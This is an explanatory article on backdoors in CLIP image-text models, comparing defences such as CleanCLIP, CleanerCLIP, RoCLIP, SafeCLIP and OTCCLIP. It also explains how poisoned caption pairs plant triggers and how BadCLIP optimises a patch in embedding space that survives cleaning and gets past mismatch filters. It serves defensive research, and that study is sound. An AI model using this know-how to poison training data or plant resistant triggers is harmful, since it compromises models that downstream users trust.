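# Backdoor defences for CLIP against triggers optimised in embedding space, and their cost in zero-shot accuracy

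## What is a backdoor in CLIP, and how are its strength and a defence's cost measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that places images and written captions in one shared space of vectors, so that a photograph lies close to text describing it. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021. Developers use them to classify and search images, to filter datasets, and as the visual part of larger models that answer questions about pictures. The models learn from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs gathered from the web, which nobody checks by hand. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few pairs to this data or by publishing an altered copy of a model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored CLIP model handles ordinary photographs normally but assigns almost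 any photograph containing the trigger to a target the attacker chose.

Since 2023 researchers have published a series of methods for removing such backdoors. The early ones worked well against simple triggers, such as a patch of noise, but often much less well against triggers that an attacker computes from the model's own vectors. Removal also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Judging a defence requires knowing what CLIP computes, what the attacker changes, and what the two standard metrics measure.

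### How CLIP matches images with captions

A CLIP model has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. These vectors are called embeddings. The model scales each embedding to length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

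Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original models on 400 million pairs. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs and has to pick out the N true pairings among the N × N possible ones. The loss, in the form that Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, give for it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

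where $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of the j-th image and its caption, and τ is a temperature that the model learns along with everything else.

In the first sum, the model must pick each image's caption from all N captions in the batch. The numerator grows with the image's similarity to its own caption, and the denominator sums the same term over every caption. Their ratio is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. In the second sum, the model must pick each caption's image from all N images. Lowering the loss therefore makes true pairs more similar and the N² − N mismatched pairs less similar. Dividing the cosine similarities by τ before they become probabilities magnifies small differences between them. Radford and colleagues capped this scaling at a factor of 100 to keep training stable.

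The formula has no term for whether a caption is true. All it uses is which caption arrived with which image.

After training, the same comparison gives a classifier. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", embeds each caption, and assigns an image to the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with it:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \langle f(x),\,g(t_c)\rangle$$

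Here f is the image encoder, g the text encoder and $t_c$ the caption for class c. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples from the task. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best of the 2021 CLIP models reached 76.2%. Zero-shot accuracy depends on the captions as well as the model. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by putting "A photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 caption templates.

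### How poisoned pairs tie a trigger to a target

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) introduced the first backdoors in CLIP-type models. The attacker adds a trigger to some ordinary images, gives them captions that name the target, and mixes these poisoned pairs into the training data, without changing the loss or the training code. Training treats the poisoned pairs as true pairs, so it raises the similarity between the triggered images and the target's captions. The images may show dogs, kitchens or cars, but the trigger is the only feature they share that predicts the caption, so the image encoder learns to recognise it.

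Training could also lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the triggered images, which wouldn't help an attacker who wants the image encoder to misbehave. Carlini and Terzis avoided this by using many different captions for the target. Moving the embedding of one visual pattern is easier than moving the embeddings of many sentences, so training mostly moves the triggered images' embeddings.

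A backdoor shows up clearly in CLIP's embeddings. With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, two unrelated images that both carried the trigger had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for two untouched images. Bansal and colleagues compared each photograph with its own triggered copy. They defined distance as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity and found an average of 1.62 in a poisoned model and 0.4 in a clean one, equivalent to cosines of 0.19 and 0.8. In the poisoned model, adding the trigger therefore removes most of the information about the picture from its embedding. The triggered images formed their own cluster, away from real photographs of the target (the average distance was 1.5). The attack still works because zero-shot classification looks for the nearest caption, not the nearest image.

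A small number of poisoned image-caption pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues trained models from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of about 3 million captioned web images, with "banana" as the target. With 75 poisoned pairs, or one in 40,000, the model assigned 95.26% of triggered images to "banana". That share rose to 98.1% with 300 pairs and 99.94% with 1,500.

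These numbers depend on the training set-up. Carlini and Terzis used the same dataset and the same type of image encoder, but 300 poisoned pairs, or one in ten thousand, gave them a success rate of only about 50%, which is still a working backdoor. The position of the patch probably does not explain the gap, because Bansal and colleagues placed it at random, and Carlini and Terzis found that the attack had almost no effect with random placement at 75 pairs. Neither team isolated the cause, but they also differed in training length (64 passes over the data for Bansal and colleagues, 30 for Carlini and Terzis) and in captions. Bansal and colleagues used phrases like "a photo of a banana", close to the captions used at test time, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the dataset.

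### A small example

Suppose a classifier chooses among three captions for a photograph of a dog, and then does the same after a small patch is added to the photograph. The cosine similarities below are invented.

| Model | Image | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a car" | "a photo of a banana" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Dog | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 | dog |
| Clean | Dog with patch | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 | dog |
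| Poisoned | Dog | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 | dog |
| Poisoned | Dog with patch | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 | banana |

The patch barely changes the similarities in the clean model. The poisoned model gives the plain photograph nearly the same similarities as the clean model does, so a user who tests it on ordinary images has no reason to be suspicious. Adding the patch in the poisoned model moves "banana" from last place to first. At CLIP's maximum stretching factor of 100, its lead of 0.12 over "dog" makes "banana" about 160,000 times as probable.

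### The hand-made triggers

Most tests of defences include several triggers that are fixed in advance without using the model. The oldest is the patch from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a small pattern stuck onto the image. In CLIP experiments it is usually a square of random noise covering about half a percent of the picture. The Blended trigger, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), is a faint overlay across the whole image. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduced SIG, a weak sinusoidal wave that appears as soft vertical bands. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly along a smooth, fixed field and adds no new content. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) puts a trigger only on images that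 actually show the target, so that no label looks wrong to a person inspecting the data.

Label-consistent poisoning is a rule for choosing which images to poison, and it can be combined with many trigger patterns. Barni and colleagues used it with their wave pattern. The rule makes the backdoor harder to plant. If a picture already shows a banana, the model can match it to its caption from the banana alone, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. In the CleanCLIP experiments, 1,500 poisoned pairs gave 83.58% success with label-consistent poisoning and over 99% with the patch, the overlay and the warp.

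Papers classify WaNet inconsistently. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) groups it with attacks that need access to the model. However, Nguyen and Tran draw the warp at random before training starts, so the pattern is hand-made. Their original attack needed control over training, which they used to make the backdoor harder to detect. Bansal and colleagues left out that control and used the warp for ordinary data poisoning.

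An attacker computes an optimised trigger from a model's embeddings so that images containing the trigger move towards the target in embedding space. The attacker needs a model to do this, which is one reason it matters who the attacker is.

### Who attacks and who defends

The weakest attacker in this literature can only contribute data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few examples. This threat is realistic for CLIP because its training data comes from web pages that outsiders can edit. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers gained control, at low cost, of a fraction of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

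A stronger attacker trains the model and publishes it. Gu and colleagues described a user who outsources training, or downloads a finished model from an online repository, and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. The attacker can then alter the data, the training settings or the weights, as long as the model passes that check. With CLIP, anyone can download OpenAI's weights, fine-tune them on poisoned pairs and upload the result under a plausible name. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists community fine-tuned checkpoints and outsourced training among the possible sources of such models.

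Defenders differ just as much in what they have access to. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training, or when the model is in use. A defender with the training data can look for poisoned pairs and discard them, or train in a way that keeps the backdoor from forming. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can do neither, because they don't have the training data. They have the weights and perhaps some data believed to be clean, on which they can fine-tune the model. Singh and colleagues assume 250,000 clean pairs, which is 1/1,600 of the number OpenAI trained on. The removal step in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) requires the delivered model and a small set of clean, labelled images for the task at hand. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy consider a defender with less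 access, who can only send images to the model and read the embeddings.

These differences limit comparisons between defences. A method that filters training data may work very well but be useless to someone who has only a downloaded checkpoint.

### The usual test bed

Most experiments on removing backdoors from CLIP use the same setup. Researchers start with OpenAI's released model, using either ResNet-50, a convolutional network, or ViT-B/32, a transformer that splits the image into 32-by-32-pixel squares, as the image encoder. They plant the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on CC3M pairs, some of them poisoned, usually with "banana" as the target. They then apply the defence, typically with other CC3M pairs as the clean data, and measure the outcome on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues add a retrieval test on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. In this test, the attack succeeds if the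 target caption is among the five that the model ranks closest to a triggered image.

Fine-tuning avoids the expense of training CLIP from scratch, but it takes a much larger share of poisoned pairs. Singh and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned pairs with 400,000 clean ones, or about 0.5%, which is 200 times the share in the 75-pair experiment. Bansal and colleagues used 1,500 in 500,000 when they poisoned OpenAI's model. These fine-tuning experiments show how well a backdoor resists removal, but they are poor evidence of how few poisoned pairs an attacker would need in a web-scale training run.

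The starting accuracy differs too. Models trained from scratch on CC3M reach only about 19% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's ResNet-50 model reaches 59.6%. A loss of two points is therefore about a tenth of the CC3M models' accuracy and about a thirtieth of OpenAI's.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Unless a source names another task, it means zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Papers sometimes report different quantities under the same heading. For example, when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, clean accuracy rose from about 19% to about 41%. This rise does not show that the cleaning improved CLIP, because the first number is zero-shot accuracy and the second comes from a model trained on the task it was tested on.

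Attack success rate (ASR) measures the backdoor. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr\left[\,f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\ \middle|\ y\neq y_{\text{target}}\,\right]$$

where T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, f the whole classifier and y the true class. In words: take test images that do not belong to the target class, add the trigger to each, and count the share that the model assigns to the target. The condition after the bar excludes images already in the target class, since a photograph of a banana that the model labels "banana" is no evidence of a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues count in the same way. Singh and colleagues describe their ASR simply as the percentage of triggered samples that the model labels "banana", without mentioning the exclusion.

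Counting images of the target class, here banana, could change the attack success rate on ImageNet by at most 0.1 points, because the validation set has 50 images per class among 50,000. The effect is much larger with few classes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy test on STL-10 and Imagenette, which have ten classes each. With ten equally large classes, a flawless model without a backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% if the count included the target class.

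A defence has to lower ASR while preserving clean accuracy. A model so damaged that it picks among the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random would have an ASR of 0.1%, but its clean accuracy would also be 0.1%. Papers therefore report the two numbers as a pair, called an operating point, for each setting of a defence. Most defences have an adjustable strength, and increasing it usually lowers both ASR and clean accuracy, so one defence can produce many operating points.

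The cost of a defence is the clean accuracy it removes, which depends on the model used as the baseline. In the CleanCLIP experiment on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, the original had a clean accuracy of 59.6% and an ASR of 0%. Poisoning changed these to 58.4% and 94.6%, and the defence then brought them to 57% and 17%, so about one triggered image in six still reached the target. The defence lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points relative to the poisoned model, which is the only one a real defender would have. The total drop from the original was 2.6 points, but poisoning caused 1.2 of them.

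## How do defences built around image and caption patterns work?

CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, cut the attack success rate on OpenAI's model from 94.6% to 17%. It fine-tunes a trained model on clean image-caption pairs. Fine-tuning with CLIP's ordinary loss can leave a backdoor almost intact, so CleanCLIP adds a loss that trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Later methods rewrite the captions more drastically or act while the model is still being trained. Each method relies on an assumption about the trigger or the poisoned captions, and will probably fail when that assumption is false.

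### CleanCLIP's two losses

CleanCLIP makes an altered copy of every image and every caption in a batch of clean pairs. Images go through AutoAugment, a set of whole-image changes such as rotations and shifts in colour or contrast. Captions go through Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which replaces some words with synonyms and moves or deletes others at random. The added loss, which this section calls the augmentation loss, is

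$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

where $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the embeddings of the altered copies. In the first sum, the model must pick an image's own altered copy from the altered copies of all N images in the batch. The second sum sets the same task for captions. CleanCLIP then adds this loss to the contrastive loss from CLIP's original training:

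$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\times(\text{contrastive loss})+\lambda_2\times(\text{augmentation loss})$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default.

The augmentation loss does not compare images with captions, so it does not maintain the link between the trigger and the target's captions. The image encoder can lower this loss only by encoding what the picture shows, but the effect on the trigger is indirect because the clean data contain no triggered images. Fine-tuning changes the weights the trigger depends on, and none of the clean pairs reverses the change.

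Bansal and colleagues tested each loss separately on models they trained from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. They fine-tuned the models for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs, about 3% of the training data. All values are percentages, and the clean accuracy is for the model with the BadNets patch.

| Fine-tuning loss | CA | ASR, BadNets patch | ASR, Blended overlay | ASR, WaNet warp |
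|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.06 | 99.94 | 99.45 | 99.17 |
| Contrastive loss only | 18.49 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Augmentation loss only | 13.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10 | 10.46 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

The contrastive loss alone had almost no effect on the backdoor, probably because the poisoned model already matched clean images with clean captions and had little to learn from more such pairs. The augmentation loss alone removed the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy by nearly a third. With no term aligning images with captions, the model lost some of its true associations along with the false one. Using both losses kept clean accuracy within a point of its starting value, but the model still classified about one in ten patched images as the target.

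The embeddings also moved in the expected direction. The average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a model trained without poisoned data. But the distance between triggered images and real photographs of the target, a banana, also fell, from 1.5 to 0.5, so after cleaning a triggered image was about as close to a banana as to its own original. This suggests that distances in the cleaned model had shrunk in general, which makes the first drop weaker evidence than it looks. Bansal and colleagues got better evidence from a linear classifier trained on the image encoder's output, without captions. The attack success rate was 89.81% with the poisoned encoder and 3.73% with the cleaned one, with no loss of clean accuracy.

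The experiment on OpenAI's model used 250,000 clean pairs and a learning rate ten times lower. It ended with a 17% attack success rate and 57% clean accuracy, so the defence left more of the backdoor in the stronger model than in the small one.

### What CleanCLIP takes for granted

CleanCLIP doesn't require the user to specify the target label or the type of attack, and Bansal and colleagues write that it makes no assumptions about either. However, the image half of its augmentation loss trains the model to ignore only the kinds of change that AutoAugment makes, so it directly targets only triggers that resemble those changes. Any other trigger has to weaken as a side effect of the fine-tuning.

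The experiments with less clean data fit this reading. With only 10,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced the warp to 0.16% and the overlay to 5.9% but left the patch at 53%. The patch was still at 50.32% with 50,000 pairs, but fell to 10.46% with 100,000. Bansal and colleagues concluded that visible patches are harder to remove from the model than faint changes across the whole picture. This may be because AutoAugment also changes the whole picture, though they did not test this.

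The ranking of triggers can change, however. When the clean pairs came from SBU Captions, another collection of web photographs, the patch's ASR fell to 2.5% and the overlay's only to 19.74%. With COCO the order reversed, to 29.31% for the patch and 0% for the overlay. Clean accuracy in these runs dropped from about 19% to about 15%. Bansal and colleagues put this down to the difference between the datasets, but they had also raised the learning rate fiftyfold, which could also have caused it. An ASR for CleanCLIP therefore describes one combination of trigger, clean data and settings. Singh and colleagues later found that simple structured patterns get past CleanCLIP. A heavier weight on the augmentation loss lowers the ASR for the overlay.

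CleanCLIP also needs data free of poisoned examples. When Bansal and colleagues used the same combined loss to train a model from scratch on poisoned data, the patch attack still succeeded 90.72% of the time and the overlay attack 99.16%. Only the label-consistent attack failed, succeeding 0.01% of the time.

### Rewriting the captions

CleanCLIP makes only mild changes to captions, such as replacing "photo" with "picture" or dropping a word. These changes usually preserve the meaning, so the caption's embedding should stay roughly where it was. *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is too weak against BadCLIP, an attack whose optimised trigger moves images into the region where the target's real captions already lie. If the captions' embeddings barely move, the region the attacker aimed for also stays roughly in place.

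Xun and colleagues' defence, CleanerCLIP, keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third, which uses two new versions of some of the captions. For the factual version, a parser extracts the subject, verb and object, sometimes with their adjectives. "A small brown dog happily chasing a red ball in the park" might become "brown dog chasing red ball". The counterfactual version then replaces either the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, chosen at random. It might read "brown dog burying red ball" or "brown lamp chasing red cloud". The replacement words come from lists of 3,000 terms, which the team compiled with WordNet (a database of English word meanings) and ChatGPT.

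The third loss has the same form as CLIP's, but the counterfactual captions enter the denominator as extra wrong answers. An image must match its factual caption better than it matches a sentence that differs in one respect. Since the defender doesn't know which word the attacker has tied to the trigger, the method varies all of them. In the total loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanerCLIP}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{p-n}}$$

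$\mathcal{L}_{\text{p-n}}$ is the factual-counterfactual term, and a larger β relative to α gave a lower ASR.

Xun and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model in six ways, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, and compared three ways of cleaning it. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent. SSBA is an invisible trigger that differs from image to image.

| Attack | No defence | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
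|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.28 | 62.14 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Blended | 68.7 | 40.45 | 13.29 | 12.84 |
| SIG | 80.08 | 7.71 | 10.06 | 1.41 |
| WaNet | 91.83 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| SSBA | 50.08 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 1.06 |
| BadCLIP | 99.27 | 96.22 | 69.87 | 17.85 |

CleanerCLIP's extra captions helped most against BadCLIP. After CleanCLIP, the model still classified more than two thirds of BadCLIP's triggered images as the attacker's target, compared with fewer than one in five after CleanerCLIP. CleanCLIP already worked well against the hand-made triggers, and the extra captions made almost no difference against the overlay trigger.

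Ordinary fine-tuning with the contrastive loss also removed WaNet in Xun and colleagues' experiments, whereas in the CleanCLIP experiments the same trigger still worked 98% of the time afterwards. Xun and colleagues added their backdoors in five passes of fine-tuning at a low learning rate, while Bansal and colleagues trained theirs in from the start. A backdoor added late and with little training is probably easier to remove, although other settings also differed.

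There are two reasons for caution about the BadCLIP result. Xun and colleagues rewrote 1,000 captions per pass for the hand-made triggers but 3,000 for BadCLIP, because fewer did not suppress the attack, and a real defender would not know which attack to prepare for. Always using 3,000 seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly, from 51.53% with 50 rewritten captions to 51.29%. The larger problem is that the clean data came from the same 500,000-pair subset of CC3M that the attacker had used, a closer match than most defenders could expect.

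The cleaning also reduced accuracy more than in the original CleanCLIP experiment. On the BadCLIP model, clean accuracy fell from 58.77% to 52.61% with CleanCLIP and to 51.29% with CleanerCLIP. Xun and colleagues used a learning rate 4.5 times higher than Bansal and colleagues used on the same type of model, and the learning rate strongly affects how much accuracy is lost.

CleanerCLIP assumes that an image trigger depends on the exact wording of the target's captions or their position in embedding space, so that disturbing the text encoder will break the link between trigger and target. It should work less well against a trigger that stays near the target even when the captions are reworded. Xun and colleagues did not test it against attacks that put the trigger in the text.

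### Breaking up poisoned pairs during training

When CLIP is trained from scratch, discarding pairs whose image and caption don't match can remove most of the clean data along with the poisoned pairs. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) tested this defence after the first pass over the data, when poisoned and clean pairs are easiest to tell apart. It set the threshold using knowledge of which pairs were poisoned, which a real defender would lack. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, discarding 95% of the poisoned pairs also discarded 87.7% of the clean ones. Web captions often describe their images loosely, so low similarity is weak evidence of an attack.

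Bansal and colleagues had similar trouble with Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from ordinary image classification that flags suspicious examples and makes the model unlearn them. Their adaptation found 64.66% of the patched pairs, but the patch still worked 99.89% of the time. It found only 3 of 1,500 label-consistent pairs.

RoCLIP, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed instead, keeps all the images but sometimes changes their captions. On every third pass, it pairs each image with the most similar caption from a pool of other captions, about 2% of the dataset in size. The pool changes throughout training. For a clean photograph of a dog, the most similar caption will usually also be about a dog. If an attacker has added a trigger to the photograph and given it a caption about bananas, the most similar caption in the pool should still be about a dog, provided that the image's embedding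 still mostly reflects the dog. RoCLIP also alters images and captions at random, much as CleanCLIP does.

These defences assume that early in training a poisoned image is not yet close to the target's captions. Yang and colleagues observed that similarity rises quickly for clean pairs and more slowly for poisoned ones, because thousands of clean dog pictures, for example, push the model in the same direction, while the poisoned pairs don't. When 150 of a million training pairs were poisoned, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a corner-patch trigger from 78% to 0%.

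It is less clear whether the re-pairing is responsible for the protection against backdoors. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, the random alterations alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, and the caption pool alone cut it to 0.67%. The pool made a visible difference only for targeted poisoning, an attack that changes the prediction for one chosen image and uses no trigger. With the alterations alone, 12.5% of these attacks succeeded, compared with none with the pool.

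RoCLIP also lowers zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 9.6% with ordinary training on the same million pairs to 6.63%. That is a relative loss of nearly a third, though Yang and colleagues describe overall zero-shot performance as similar.

### Separating pairs, and comparing them in finer detail

The same three researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), tried to avoid that loss with SafeCLIP, described in *Better Safe than Sorry*. For the first five passes through the data, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Similar images cluster together, as do similar captions, and because images and captions are never paired, no trigger can become linked to a target. SafeCLIP then trains for one pass with CLIP's contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, to bring matching groups of images and captions loosely together.

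SafeCLIP then computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two bell curves, one for high similarities and one for low. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the high-similarity curve form the "safe" set. SafeCLIP applies CLIP's loss only to this set. For all other pairs, it continues to train on the images and captions separately. After each pass, it expands the safe set by 1% of the full dataset.

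In CC3M, 17.79% of the pairs qualified as safe at the start. About 0.0006% of these were poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the full data. In a test with targeted poisoning, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set after the single slow pass, compared with 12.28% without the pass and 6.8% after two passes.

On CC3M, SafeCLIP lowered the patch's ASR from 100% to 0% and the overlay's from 100% to 0.3%. ImageNet accuracy was 18.2% with SafeCLIP, 19.4% without a defence and 5.8% with RoCLIP. RoCLIP's lower accuracy may come partly from its shorter training. Yang and colleagues used 24 passes instead of 48 because more attacks succeeded with longer training.

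These experiments also suggest why CleanCLIP's loss fails on poisoned data. Triggered images resemble one another, so training on images alone can group them tightly, and the contrastive loss then associates the whole group with the target's captions. SafeCLIP guards against this by comparing each image with its nearest neighbour in a random pool instead of with its own altered copy. This works only while triggered images are rare. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, Yang and colleagues could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up.

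SafeCLIP assumes that poisoned image-caption pairs are rare and look mismatched to a barely trained model. It reduced the success rate of label-consistent poisoning from 58.3% to 0% on CC3M, even though that attack uses true captions and so its pairs should not look mismatched. In a related test with true captions, 94.5% of the triggered images still ended up outside the safe set, apparently because the trigger made them look less like their category.

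Both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP judge a pair by one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argued that such summaries hide small inconsistencies. Their method, OTCCLIP, re-pairs images with captions from a pool as RoCLIP does, but compares regions of the image with individual words. It computes the distance

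$$d=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})$$

where $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between image region u and word v, and $T_{uv}$ is how much of region u the method assigns to word v. Every region has a fixed amount to give and every word a fixed amount to receive, so a caption can't score well by matching one region and ignoring the rest. (In practice Zhang and colleagues add a smoothing term that makes the minimum faster to find.) This should help against a small patch in particular. The patch may dominate the summary vector, but most regions still show a dog.

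Zhang and colleagues used much more poisoned data than the earlier experiments. With 0.5% of a million CC3M pairs poisoned, the overlay succeeded 99.3% of the time without a defence, 23.71% with RoCLIP, 5.47% with SafeCLIP and 0.3% with OTCCLIP. On COCO, with 5% poisoned, the attack success rate was 36.67% with SafeCLIP and 0% with OTCCLIP. The SafeCLIP result is consistent with its stated weakness at high poison rates.

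Zhang and colleagues also report that OTCCLIP has the best ImageNet accuracy, 10.5%, against 9.6% for CLIP without a defence. This comparison is less reliable because their accuracies for undefended CLIP and RoCLIP exactly match those in the original RoCLIP experiments, so they probably come from there and not from new training runs. The models in the RoCLIP experiments were trained for 24 passes through the data, and OTCCLIP was trained for 32.

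Like RoCLIP, OTCCLIP relies on the image not matching its poisoned caption and on the attacker controlling only the data. Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the training process, and they count BadCLIP among these. They did optimise a patch against their own distance measure, but the attack failed on both datasets they tried.

Text-based attacks have been a harder test of these defences' assumptions about captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisoned training data with natural-sounding captions whose background details suited the target, and in some attacks put the trigger in the text. RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP all failed to stop these attacks.

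## How is a trigger optimised in embedding space, and why should it survive cleaning?

If a backdoor's trigger is a square of random noise and its target is "banana", only the poisoned pairs link the two in CLIP's embedding space. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead search, before poisoning, for a pattern that CLIP already embeds near the target. BadCLIP does this with a small patch, and BadVision does it with a faint change to the whole image. Both backdoors largely survived fine-tuning on clean data in their original experiments. The BadCLIP paper gives a plausible explanation for this but derives only a small part of it.

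### Earlier attacks in feature space

The idea comes from attacks on ordinary image classifiers, which turn an image into a vector of features and draw class boundaries among those vectors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, looked for a training image that a person would assign to one class but whose features match a test image from another class:

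$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

Here f computes the features, t is the test image that the attacker wants the classifier to misclassify, and b is a clean image from the other class. β sets how closely the poison image p must resemble b. A person would label p correctly. A classifier that trains on p extends the region for b's class to include p, and the region then also includes t because t has almost the same features.

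When the victim retrained only the last layer, a single poison image succeeded in all 1,099 trials of a dog-versus-fish classification task. Retraining every layer changed the features so that the poison image moved back among images of its own class, and success rates reached only 60% even with about 50 poison images. Closeness in feature space helps an attacker only while the features stay roughly the same, and fine-tuning CLIP changes them.

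Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) built a backdoor from the same idea in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. They drew a secret patch at random, then optimised poison images to look like the target class while matching the features of other images that carried the patch. The patch therefore never appeared in the training data. In one case, adding it to new images cut accuracy from 98% to 40%.

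TrojVQA, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures, optimises the trigger patch. *BadCLIP* (2024) describes a version for CLIP in its supplementary material. This version fits the patch to a single sentence, "This is a yellow banana", and also needs a trigger word in the caption.

### What BadCLIP optimises

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, fit the patch to many captions and also to real photographs of the target. They keep the weights of OpenAI's model fixed while they search for a patch δ that minimises, in schematic form,

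$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\delta)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ d(\text{triggered},\text{target image})-d(\text{triggered},\text{original})+m\bigr)$$

where d is a distance between image embeddings, λ sets the weight of the image part, and m is a margin.

The text term is CLIP's contrastive loss with the target's captions as the correct matches. If the target is "banana", a photograph of a dog with the patch must match captions about bananas better than it matches the other captions in the batch. The image term uses only images, pulling the patched dog photograph towards real photographs of bananas and pushing it away from the same photograph without the patch. Once the patched image is closer to the banana photographs than to its original by the margin m, the image term is zero and only the text term shapes the patch.

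The noise patch moves images close to the target's captions but not to real photographs of the target, and the image part addresses this weakness.

After optimising the trigger, the attacker poisons CLIP as they would with a hand-made patch, using its usual loss. Liang and colleagues assume the attacker controls training and publishes the model, but they note that an attacker could instead release only the poisoned dataset, because the loss is standard.

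The captions are natural ones from real data, such as "cheerful baby is eating a banana", so a filter that checks only captions would not flag them. The caption doesn't match the photograph, which in this example shows a plant with berries. A filter that compares images with captions might detect the mismatch, but the patch raises the similarity that such a filter would measure. Liang and colleagues used Anti-Backdoor Learning to remove the 2,000 most suspicious pairs and trained on the rest. The attack success rate was then 70.01% for the BadNets patch and 89.03% for BadCLIP.

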